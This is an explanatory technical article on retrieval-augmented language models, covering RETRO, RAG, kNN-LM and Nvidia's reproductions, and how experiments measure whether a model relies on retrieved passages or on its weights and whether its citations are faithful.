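# Retrieval-augmented language models: how training with retrieval changes what a model relies on and what it cites

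## What a retrieval-augmented language model is, and how reliance and citation are tested

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up documents before or while it writes and uses what it finds to produce its output. An ordinary language model can draw only on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A retrieval-augmented model also has a *datastore*, a collection of texts outside the weights that it can search, and a *retriever*, which picks texts from the datastore for a given query. Each piece of retrieved text that the model receives is a *passage*. This design lets an operator update the system by editing the datastore, without retraining, and lets a reader check a statement against the passage it cites.

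A retrieval-augmented language model may have the right passage in its input and still answer from its weights. When this happens, editing the passage doesn't change the answer, and the citation points to a text the model didn't use. How often this happens depends partly on the model's training. Finding out takes an experiment, because the output looks the same whether the model used the passage or its weights.

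Most of the basic designs date from 2019 to 2022. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) added a lookup to a model that was already trained. In 2020, Google's REALM brought retrieval into pretraining, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its usual abbreviation, RAG. RETRO and Atlas followed in 2022. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) dates the field's rapid growth from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The early systems' scores are out of date, but their ways of connecting a model to a datastore are still in use.

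### Two places to keep a fact

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *loss* at each token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. *Perplexity* is e raised to the average loss over a text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four tokens at each step.

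A language model can't work out the year in "The Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1874" (the lighthouse is invented) from grammar, so it can predict the year with confidence only if its weights store it. Knowledge stored in the weights is called *parametric memory*, and answering from it without retrieved text is called *closed-book* answering. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, Lewis and colleagues listed a closed-book score of 34.5% for the 11-billion-parameter model T5. Their own system scored 44.5% with a 400-million-parameter generator and Wikipedia as its datastore.

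That datastore held 21 million passages of 100 words each. The retriever searches it using *text embeddings*, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a neural network computes so that related texts get similar vectors. It embeds the query and returns the passages with the closest vectors, which is called *nearest-neighbour search*. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness by the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow, so large systems search approximately. They group the vectors beforehand and search only the most promising groups, so they occasionally miss a close match. BM25, an older method that is still common, uses no embeddings. It ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and it did slightly better than the learned retriever on a fact-checking task full of names.

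### Where retrieval enters

Retrieval can be added *at inference only*, after the model has been trained. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, then used a frozen retriever to place the five best passages before each test question. Any skill such a model has at using passages comes from training on ordinary text.

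It can also enter *in fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned on questions and answers, with no labels for the right passage. Their model computes the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ as a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor comes from the retriever and the second from the generator. The loss falls when the retriever gives more weight to a passage that makes the correct answer likely, so the retriever learns from the answers alone. The passage embeddings stayed fixed because recomputing 21 million of them during training takes a lot of computation.

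Or retrieval is there from the start, *in pretraining*, while the model first picks up language and facts. The newest case is from November 2026. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, inserted search queries and search results into ordinary documents and trained models on the mixture from scratch. They used *loss masking*, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss. With $R$ for the positions of the search results, the loss is

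$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin R} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model can use a search result to predict the text after it, but nothing trains it to reproduce the result itself.

Ponkshe and colleagues measured the effect on perplexity by comparing two models of 360 million parameters on 400 held-out documents. Inserting search results lowered the search-pretrained model's perplexity on the original text from 7.96 to 7.44, but raised the conventional model's from 7.57 to 10.01. Part of that rise may be because the conventional model wasn't trained on text interrupted by search results, so it is fairer to compare the two kinds of model after fine-tuning both on search examples. After that fine-tuning, the search-pretrained models were still better at question answering, more clearly at small sizes. When both kinds of model used the same queries, the advantage held at 400 million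 and 1.4 billion parameters but reversed at 3.3 billion.

### How retrieved text reaches the model

The least intrusive route leaves the network alone and mixes retrieval into its *output probabilities*. The standard example is kNN-LM, the system of Khandelwal and colleagues. For every position in a text collection, its datastore holds an embedding of the words so far, paired with the word that came next. At inference the system embeds the current context, finds the 1,024 nearest entries and turns their next words into a probability distribution, with nearer entries counting for more. The final prediction is a weighted average of that distribution and the model's own:

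$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the model alone gives "1874" a probability of 0.10 after "The Port Ellery lighthouse opened in", and the neighbours give it 0.80. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best setting on the Wikipedia corpus WikiText-103, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275.

On that corpus, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training, although the datastore held only text the model had already trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) traced 55% of the performance to combining two internal representations of the input, which needs no retrieval. Lower perplexity with a datastore attached is therefore weak evidence that retrieved facts caused the improvement.

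The second route puts passages *in the prompt*, next to the question. This requires no change to the architecture and works with any model that can read the extra text, but irrelevant passages can distract the model and input length is limited. The last route is *cross-attention*, in which added layers use passages that a separate component has encoded. RETRO works this way. A model needs training to use these layers.

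The way retrieved text enters the model affects how easily we can tell where an answer came from. In kNN-LM, the formula shows the datastore's share directly, which is 0.20 of the 0.275 above. When a passage enters through a prompt or a cross-attention layer, the network combines it with information stored in its weights, and no term separates the two. Experimenters then have to intervene and observe how the output changes.

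### Three tests of reliance

*Reliance* is how much an output would change if a given source, either a passage or the model's weights, were changed or removed. Suppose a user asks, "In what year did the Port Ellery lighthouse open?" The retriever returns a passage with the sentence about 1874, and the model answers "1874".

**Removing the passage** tests whether the model needed it. If the answer changes from "1874" to "1902" or "I don't know", the model needed the passage. If the answer stays "1874", the model could have answered without the passage but may still have used it when it was there. The test can't settle this, because the model's weights or a second passage with the same date could have supplied the answer once the first passage was removed.

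Probabilities give a finer measure of reliance than answers do. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a statement's log-probability falls when the cited text is removed from the full context. If the probability of "1874" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the log-probability drops by ln 3, about 1.1; if it falls only to 0.85, the drop is 0.06. The paper also tests whether the cited text is enough by keeping only that text. A high score on this second test doesn't show that the model relied on the text, since a model that has memorized the date needs no text at all.

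**Altering the fact** shows whether the model relied on the passage or on its weights, which removing the passage does not. The tester changes 1874 to 1891 in the passage and asks the question again. This creates a *knowledge conflict*, a case where a retrieved passage contradicts what the model has stored in its weights. An answer of "1891" shows that the passage decided the answer, and "1874" shows that the weights overrode it. Any other year means that the conflict led the model away from both. The test requires a model that has the original date in its weights, so *FIDES* (2026) selects questions with strong memorized answers and runs each one with and without the passage. The other passages must also not mention the date, or the model faces a conflict between passages as well, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists as a separate kind.

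Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made this a standard method. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about whom the United States fought in the First World War, and their model still answered "Germany". Their summary figure is the memorization ratio, over questions the model got right with the unaltered passage:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

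Here $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ is the share of substituted ones. If 30 of 100 answers keep the original, 50 follow the passage and 20 do neither, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio excludes the 20 answers that do neither, so a low ratio does not guarantee that the model read the passage correctly.

Results with this test vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 47% rate of keeping the memorized answer in the 2021 experiments with a 96% rate of following the passage in work by Xie and colleagues (2024). It attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since the 2021 experiments only swapped a name in the passage, while Xie and colleagues used fluently written counter-evidence. Training also affects the results. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorized answers in fewer than 3.6% of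 cases on Natural Questions when the model had trained with many passages per question, and Longpre and colleagues cut them to a negligible level by training on altered passages. A single reliance figure for "language models" would therefore mean little, because reliance depends on the model, its training and how the experimenter wrote the false passage.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 facts from their training documents, with no evidence, true evidence or false evidence (such as giving Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879). Both true and false evidence moved the search-pretrained models further than the conventional ones. The search-pretrained models also did worse on question-answering tasks without evidence and better with it, as expected if pretraining with search had shifted reliance from the weights to the passage.

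One test **swaps the passage** for one about a different lighthouse, at Cape Morrow, which opened in 1902. If the model answers "1902", it takes a year from whatever text it gets, without matching the text to the question. If it answers "1874", the weights can supply the date. If it declines to answer, it depended on the original passage and can detect an irrelevant one. Removing the passage can't show whether the model detects irrelevant text, and it also changes the length and form of the prompt, which a swap roughly preserves. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses swapping and alteration as separate controls. It asks each question with a document from an unrelated example, and also with two copies of the right document that differ only in one invented fact, so that a lucky guess isn't mistaken for reading.

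An experimenter can also swap the whole datastore. Lewis and colleagues asked their model about 82 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders when it used Wikipedia from the matching year, but only 12% and 4% when it used Wikipedia from the other year. For these questions, the model's answers depended almost entirely on the datastore. The 12% it got right for 2016 could come from the weights, or from 2018 articles that still mention the previous office-holder.

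### Citation correctness and citation faithfulness

A citation is a pointer that the system attaches to a statement in its output. A model relies on a passage if the passage affects that output. It can rely on a passage without citing it, or cite one that had no effect.

*Citation correctness* means that the cited passage supports the statement. *Citation faithfulness* also requires that the model relied on the passage to produce the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction and calls the typical failure *post-rationalization*: the model writes "1874" from parametric memory, then attaches a passage that seems to fit. The result looks the same to the reader as a faithful citation, so tests for this failure need interventions like the three above, applied to the citation as well as the answer.

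Correctness is much easier to score. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual benchmark, ALCE, which is built from 3,000 questions. ALCE uses a second language model to check whether a text *entails* a sentence, meaning that the text alone is enough to show the sentence is true. These checks are used to compute two scores.

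A sentence has a *citation recall* of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail the sentence. Otherwise, its citation recall is 0. An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences.

*Citation precision* is the average score of all citations in the answer, where each citation scores 1 or 0. A citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is "irrelevant", meaning that the cited passage does not entail the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations do entail the sentence.

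Suppose an answer has three sentences. Passage A gives the opening date, B mentions the granite walls, C gives the height, D describes the harbour ferries, and E mentions a storm but not the lamp.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| It has granite walls and stands 31 metres tall. | B, C, D | 1 | B: 1, C: 1, D: 0 |
| A storm put out its lamp in 1903. | E | 0 | E: 0 |

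Neither B nor C alone entails the second sentence, but removing either leaves it unsupported, so both count. D adds no support, so it doesn't count. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Many later papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), also report *citation F1*, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67), about 63%.

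The precision rule can give a score of 0 to citations that contain relevant evidence. If D also mentioned the granite walls, B and D would each become dispensable, and both would score 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. Their automatic judge matched human annotators on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. The choice of rule can also change precision scores substantially. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers at 39.5% precision under ALCE and 72.3% under a revised metric, while recall barely changed.

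Neither score measures faithfulness, as one of ALCE's baselines shows. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions closed-book, then used a retriever to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall on one of the three question sets was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages in its prompt. More than a quarter of the closed-book sentences therefore counted as fully supported by passages the model had never received.

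## RETRO: retrieval built into pretraining

Adding parameters to a language model gives it both more computation per token and more room to memorize its training data. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, set out to separate the two. Their system, RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), pairs a model of modest size with a very large datastore and searches it throughout pretraining. The team's measurements suggest that the model's weights don't hold fewer facts as a result, even though the datastore already holds them.

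RETRO is still the clearest test of training a model on language and retrieval together, because the team also trained ordinary models of matching sizes.

### How RETRO finds its neighbours

RETRO cuts each 2,048-token training sequence into 32 chunks of 64 tokens and searches separately for each chunk, so a single sequence can draw on dozens of documents.

Each entry in the datastore has a key for searching and a value for the model to read. To make the key, BERT, an older language model from Google, embeds a 64-token chunk and averages the result over its tokens. The value is that chunk plus its *continuation*, the 64 tokens that came next in the same document. For a chunk $C$ of the training text, the retriever looks for stored chunks $N$ at the smallest squared distance:

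$$d(C,N) = \lVert \mathrm{BERT}(C) - \mathrm{BERT}(N) \rVert_2^2$$

During training the model receives the two nearest entries, called *neighbours*, which makes 256 tokens of retrieved text per chunk.

The continuation, which shows the model how a similar text went on, helps prediction more than the matching chunk does. Borgeaud and colleagues tested this with a small model on C4, a corpus of web text. They measured *bits per byte*, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text. Lower is better, and the measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The model scored 0.987 without retrieval, 0.950 with matching chunks alone, 0.895 with continuations alone, and 0.822 with both.

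BERT's weights stay frozen while RETRO trains, so the stored vectors never go out of date, and the team could compute the neighbours for all the training data once and save them. REALM trains its retriever, so it has to re-embed its datastore repeatedly, which limits the datastore's size. RETRO searched 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation, while earlier systems with learned embeddings had used fewer than 3 billion. But because BERT is frozen, RETRO's retriever can't learn which passages help the model.

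The datastore contains the training text, so the nearest neighbour of a chunk would be the chunk itself, and its continuation would be the text the model has to predict next. To prevent this, RETRO discards neighbours from the same document. Copies in other documents still get through and inflate some of the scores.

### Chunked cross-attention

A small transformer encoder, with two layers and about 19 million parameters, turns the neighbours into vectors. Each token in a neighbour can attend to the tokens before and after it. The encoder also attends to the chunk that triggered the search, so it encodes the same passage differently for different chunks.

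The main model, or *decoder*, reads these vectors in every third layer, starting from the sixth or ninth. Let $h$ be the decoder's vector at one position, and let $Y$ be a matrix with one row for each retrieved token. In its simplest form, the operation is:

$$\mathrm{CA}(h, Y) = \mathrm{softmax}(Y K Q^{\top} h)\, Y V$$

$K$, $Q$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The product $YKQ^{\top}h$ scores each retrieved token's relevance at this position, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to take a weighted average of the rows of $YV$, then adds it to $h$. All neighbours of a chunk share one softmax, so giving more weight to a token in one neighbour leaves less for the other tokens, including those in other neighbours.

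A search for chunk $C_u$ uses all 64 of its tokens, including those the model hasn't predicted yet. If the model could read the results while it was predicting $C_u$, the neighbours would give away the answers during training. At inference the search couldn't even run, because the chunk wouldn't exist yet. Predictions in a chunk may therefore depend only on the neighbours of earlier chunks, and the log-likelihood that RETRO maximizes has this rule built in:

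$$L(X \mid \theta, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{u=1}^{l} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_\theta\big(x_{(u-1)m+i} \mid x_{<(u-1)m+i},\ \{\mathrm{Ret}(C_{u'})\}_{u'<u}\big)$$

Here $l$ is the number of chunks, $m$ is the chunk length, $\mathrm{Ret}(C)$ is the set of neighbours of $C$ in the datastore $\mathcal{D}$, and $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability of one token.

Take a toy sequence of twelve words in three chunks of four, counting each word as a token:

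- $C_1$: Port Ellery lighthouse opened
- $C_2$: in 1874 and stands
- $C_3$: 31 metres tall today

Suppose the search for $C_1$ returns an entry from another document, "Port Ellery light opened", with the continuation "in 1874 after delays". The decoder then works through the sequence like this:

| Position | Can read the neighbours of | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | none | Ellery, lighthouse, opened |
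| 4 to 7 | $C_1$ | in, 1874, and, stands |
| 8 to 11 | $C_2$ | 31, metres, tall, today |
| 12 | $C_3$ | the next word |

At position 5, after the word "in", the decoder can use the continuation "in 1874 after delays" to raise the probability of "1874". It can't read the neighbours of $C_2$ there, because the query that finds them already contains "1874". The decoder starts reading a chunk's neighbours at the chunk's last word, because the chunk is then complete and the decoder is predicting the first word of the next one.

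The first chunk gets no help from retrieval. Later chunks can use information from more neighbours than the table shows, because the decoder's self-attention connects each position to all earlier ones. When the model predicts "31", cross-attention covers only the neighbours of $C_2$, but information from the neighbours of $C_1$ can still arrive through positions 4 to 7.

### The Pile and the size of the datastore

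Borgeaud and colleagues' main claim is that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters on the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. In their reported scores, the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO beat GPT-3 on 13 of 16 parts of the Pile and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model, on 10.

Some of RETRO's advantage over GPT-3 must come from differences in training data or procedure, because RETRO's 7-billion-parameter baseline, which had no datastore, already beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 16 parts. Comparing RETRO with that baseline isolates the effect of retrieval better, and the gains varied widely. Bits per byte fell from 0.420 to 0.199 on GitHub code and from 0.803 to 0.400 on Project Gutenberg books, but only from 1.177 to 1.164 on mathematics problems. Code and old books often recur word for word across the web, so copying may explain part of the largest gains.

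The datastore had to be very large before it helped much with general web text. On C4, the ordinary model and RETRO with a datastore of 4 billion tokens, about the size of Wikipedia, both scored 0.78. RETRO's score improved to 0.75 with 180 billion tokens, 0.71 with 900 billion and 0.66 with the full collection.

In 2026, Singh and colleagues found that a datastore with one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain on their question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. At roughly that ratio, RETRO had gained only 0.01 of an eventual 0.12. But Singh and colleagues measured the probability of a correct answer to a test question, while RETRO's C4 evaluation covered every token of arbitrary web pages, for which close matches are much rarer. Their datastores also stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, while RETRO's went past 200.

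Storing one vector per chunk made a datastore of this size feasible. The team estimated that kNN-LM, which stores one vector per token, would need 15 terabytes for Wikipedia alone. RETRO needs 215 gigabytes for Wikipedia and 93 terabytes for the whole collection. With Wikipedia as the datastore for both, the two methods had similar perplexity on WikiText-103, 18.97 for RETRO and 19.54 for kNN-LM.

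### With retrieval switched off

The decoder can run without its cross-attention layers. Borgeaud and colleagues used this to run a removal test on the whole datastore at once. These are the results for their largest models:

| Test | Ordinary model | RETRO, retrieval off | RETRO, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (bits per byte) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 (bits per byte) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
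| News summaries (bits per byte) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LAMBADA, guessing a passage's last word (accuracy) | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 10.65 | 10.40 | 2.22 |

The gap between the last two columns shows that RETRO relied on retrieved neighbours when it had them, although overlap between the test text and the datastore exaggerates the gap on WikiText-103. The first two columns are nearly identical, so the model still stored knowledge in its weights after pretraining with retrieval. The retrieval-off scores are evidence against any large offloading of knowledge from RETRO's parameters into external memory, although Singh and colleagues write that systems such as RETRO suggest retrieval can do this.

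The training loss is a likely explanation. It covers every token of the training text, and the retrieved neighbours often don't contain the fact needed to predict a token, so the model has to rely on its weights. The loss also doesn't reward the model for keeping retrievable facts out of its weights.

These scores are averages over running text, though, where most tokens aren't rare facts. RETRO could have lost some obscure dates and names without moving the average. A closed-book quiz, with retrieval off, would show whether it did, but the question-answering results include a closed-book score only for the ordinary model.

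*Retrofitting*, the team's way of building a RETRO model with less training, supports the same conclusion. They took a finished ordinary model, froze its weights, and trained only the new encoder and cross-attention layers. At the 7-billion-parameter size, these make up less than 10% of the weights, and training them took 3% as many sequences as pretraining. The retrofitted models came close to RETRO models trained with retrieval from the start. The retrofitted models' decoders had learned without a datastore, so most of RETRO's gain can't come from decoder weights that adapted to having one. The team also tried training all the weights at this stage, but performance with retrieval off got worse, and freezing consistently worked better.

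Borgeaud and colleagues note that a model with access to its whole training set can copy private text directly, and they suggest removing such text from the datastore. But RETRO trains on the same collection that it searches, and its weights retain about as much as an ordinary model's. Deleting a document from the datastore therefore doesn't remove what the weights have memorized from it. They suggest that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single document can affect the weights, might solve this problem, but they didn't test it.

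### Natural Questions and the call for more reliance

To test question answering, the team fine-tuned all the weights of the largest RETRO on Natural Questions. They gave it 20 Wikipedia passages per question through cross-attention and scored it by *exact match*, the share of answers identical to a reference answer. RETRO scored 45.5%. The ordinary model, which answered closed-book, scored 30.4%, so the passages helped. Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that encodes each passage separately and lets the decoder attend to all of them, scored 51.4%.

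Adding passages raised Fusion-in-Decoder's score, but RETRO stopped improving at 20 passages. Borgeaud and colleagues hypothesised that T5's structure and pretraining produce a model that relies more on its encoder's output. T5 learns from the start to generate text from what its encoder supplies, whereas RETRO's decoder can predict most tokens from the preceding text and its weights, with the neighbours as a supplement. They proposed that future work look for ways of "forcing" RETRO to rely more on the encoder's output.

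They didn't test the hypothesis with an altered passage, so the gap could have other causes, such as RETRO's very small encoder. A team at Nvidia later found that the way passages enter the model makes a large difference.

### Nvidia's reproduction

DeepMind released neither code nor weights for RETRO. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, rebuilt it at four sizes, from 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained ordinary GPT models on the same 330 billion tokens, which also served as RETRO's datastore. Training RETRO took 12% to 26% more GPU time than training GPT at the three sizes for which they give figures. At 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity on held-out text was 10.18 for GPT and 8.10 for RETRO.

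The results on Natural Questions bear on the call for more reliance. All four models below had fine-tuning on the task:

| Model | How passages reach it | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | none | 36.1% |
| RETRO | cross-attention | 40.9% |
| GPT with retrieval | prompt | 50.9% |
| RETRO++ | best passage in the prompt, the rest through cross-attention | 54.1% |

RETRO++, the team's own variant, moves a single passage from the encoder to the prompt. This added 13.2 points, so the passages contained usable answers that RETRO failed to extract through cross-attention. The result supports the view that RETRO relied too little on its encoder, and it shows that giving the decoder the text directly works around the problem. The 3.2-point difference between the last two rows is the better estimate of what pretraining with retrieval added, because both models had a passage in the prompt.

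Wang and colleagues also evaluated open-ended text generation, which the original team had only sampled. RETRO repeated itself less than GPT at all four model sizes, with an average reduction of 21%. At 9.5 billion parameters, 1.12% of RETRO's outputs ended in a repeated phrase, compared with 1.40% of GPT's. Human raters saw almost no difference in fluency or coherence.

Retrieval moderately improved factual accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter models continued factual prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. With retrieval, the share of named entities (people, places and the like) that didn't appear in the reference source fell from 39.9% to 37.4%, and the share of sentences that the source entailed rose from 12.9% to 16.7%. When the models instead sampled at random from the more probable tokens, most of the advantage disappeared, and the source entailed very few of either model's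 sentences (3.1% against 2.9%).

The toxicity of RETRO's output depended on which datastore it searched. Given a set of standard prompts, GPT had a 37% chance of producing toxic text. RETRO had a 40% chance when it searched its pretraining corpus and a 35% chance when it searched Wikipedia. RETRO used the same weights in both cases, so the difference shows that the retrieved text influenced the tone of the output. The text retrieved from the pretraining corpus was on average more toxic than what RETRO wrote. A toxic prompt tends to retrieve toxic passages, which then make the continuation more toxic.

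On nine standard language tasks without fine-tuning, the gain was small, with an average of 60.5% against 60.0% at the largest size. When Wang and colleagues placed RETRO's top neighbour in front of the question for the ordinary GPT, GPT's accuracy fell to about 24.5%. They suggest that a model not trained with retrieved text pays too much attention to noisy passages. If so, RETRO learned when to ignore a neighbour partly through its pretraining.

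### InstructRetro

The same group then trained a much larger model. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) started from a GPT model with 43 billion parameters, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention, which brought it to 48 billion parameters, and continued pretraining for 100 billion tokens with a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens. Their control was an ordinary model trained on the same extra tokens. The retrieval version needed only 2.58% more GPU time over the whole of training.

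Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind froze the decoder's weights to keep its performance with retrieval off exactly the same. The Nvidia team wanted the best decoder, so it let the weights change during training. In a test at 823 million parameters, this gave lower perplexity than freezing them.

They next put both models through *instruction tuning*, fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. Those examples came without useful neighbours, because a search of the pretraining corpus returned mostly noise. The team therefore switched the encoder off during this stage. Afterwards they tested the model with the encoder on and off, with retrieved or supplied passages in the prompt both times. These are three of the eight question-answering and reading tests:

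| Test | Ordinary model | InstructRetro, encoder on | InstructRetro, encoder off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 37.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| NarrativeQA (word overlap, F1) | 53.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 |

Across all eight tests, the version without the encoder beat the ordinary model by a relative 7% on average. The encoder had supplied retrieved text throughout the continued pretraining, and although it made no difference to the answers, the decoder that had trained with it was better. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining with retrieval improves a model's ability to use information in its context, including its prompt. This fits the pattern across tests, since the gain was largest where the answer depends on reading a supplied text, as in NarrativeQA, and close to zero on TriviaQA, where the ordinary model already did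 well.

The experiment shows that a model can keep a benefit of pretraining with retrieval even after its encoder is removed. That benefit must be in the remaining weights, as a skill at reading passages rather than as stored facts. The experiment does not show that the encoder is useless, because instruction tuning had trained the decoder to work without it, and the prompt already contained the relevant passages, so removing the encoder took away little new information.

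### What a log of neighbours reveals

RETRO can record the neighbours it retrieved for every chunk. Borgeaud and colleagues present this as a gain in transparency, since a user can inspect or change the neighbours. They print outputs next to the neighbours and mark the words that appear in both. For existing texts, they also mark how much retrieval lowers the loss on each token.

One example is a Wikipedia article about the 2021 novel *Great Circle*, which the team collected after building the datastore. A passage on the book's reception names *Publishers Weekly*. The name also appears in the neighbours retrieved for the preceding chunk, and the loss on its tokens drops sharply when retrieval is on. Together, these are good evidence that the neighbours helped the model predict the name, whereas the log alone would show only that the name was available.

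Even the combined evidence doesn't show that a neighbour supports the statement. A passage that mentions *Publishers Weekly* in connection with another book could also make the name more probable. The model would then have relied on a passage that doesn't mention *Great Circle*, and citing it would be incorrect even though it influenced the output.

Another example prompts RETRO with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. It continued the scene almost word for word with retrieval on, but invented dialogue and got stuck repeating one line with retrieval off. The weights evidently couldn't reproduce the scene from that prompt, so the datastore must have supplied it. But both neighbours contained the scene, and switching retrieval off removes both, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

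Self-attention makes tracing even harder. In the toy sequence, the word "31" could depend on the neighbours of $C_1$ as well as those of $C_2$. Near the end of a full sequence, any of some sixty neighbours may have influenced the output, and a log of them doesn't show which ones did. But if a document never appears in the log, it can't have affected the output through retrieval, although it may still have done so through the weights.

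### Why larger models haven't followed

Nobody appears to have published a larger model of this kind since InstructRetro. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, covers RETRO, RETRO++ and InstructRetro but names no larger successor. Companies disclose little about how they pretrain their leading models, so one may exist unpublished. Borgeaud became a pre-training lead for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3, according to The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), but the episode's description doesn't suggest that Gemini uses RETRO's method.

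The case for pretraining with retrieval hasn't changed much. NVIDIA's software documentation, *RETRO Model*, describes it as a more efficient way to store facts than keeping them in parameters, and notes that an operator can update the datastore without retraining. The perplexity results support the efficiency claim, but the results with retrieval turned off qualify it, because RETRO's weights still stored facts, which an updated datastore may contradict.

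Nvidia's experiments provide most of the evidence against RETRO, although the team recommends the approach. Putting a passage in the prompt improved question answering far more than putting the same kind of passage in the encoder, and prompts work with any model. Fixed chunks are also awkward to use, because a question shorter than 64 tokens triggers no retrieval unless the operator pads it to fill a chunk. Little instruction data with good neighbours existed, so the team trained the final stage without the encoder and got slightly better results by leaving it off. The remaining benefit is a decoder that uses its context better, but getting it requires a trillion-token index during training and an encoder that has no use afterwards.

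Recent work has kept parts of RETRO's design. The search-pretrained models of Ponkshe and colleagues process search results as ordinary text, and the largest has only 3.3 billion parameters. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) keeps the cross-attention to encoded chunks but not the pretraining with retrieval. It starts with T5Gemma2, an already trained encoder-decoder model, and fine-tunes the decoder to answer questions from 20 chunks, some of them irrelevant. It then trains only about 164,000 more parameters to teach the model to select the chunks itself.

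## What retrieval contributes: copied text, renewed access and new information

RETRO predicts text better with retrieval on, but its scores don't show how the retrieved neighbours help. A neighbour may contain the words that come next, so the model only has to copy them. It may repeat training data that the weights store poorly, or it may contain information that the training data lacked. The difference matters for question answering, because a model that gains only by copying what follows a matching phrase may get little from a passage that words the answer differently.

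### RETRO's leakage analysis

Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, but shorter shared stretches remained. To see how much these helped, they split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk, they retrieved the ten nearest training chunks, with their continuations, and found the longest run of tokens that the test chunk shared with any of them. The overlap $r(C)$ of a test chunk $C$ is the length of that run divided by the length of the chunk.

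Next they recomputed bits per byte using only the chunks whose overlap was at most some limit $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} \ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} N(C)}$$

Here $\ell(C)$ is the number of bits the model needs to encode chunk $C$, and $N(C)$ is the chunk's length in bytes. The formula covers all the test text at $\alpha = 1$, but only chunks that share at most about 8 consecutive tokens with a neighbour at $\alpha = 12.5\%$.

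On C4 and WikiText-103, both RETRO and the ordinary model scored better as the overlap limit rose and the evaluation included more chunks that overlapped with the training data. RETRO improved faster. It can copy leaked text from the datastore as well as use it through its weights, while the ordinary model has only its weights. On the news summaries, which don't overlap with the training data, RETRO's advantage stayed constant. RETRO beat the ordinary model at every limit, down to 12.5%. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO does more than copy, and that leakage explains only "a modest fraction" of its gains.

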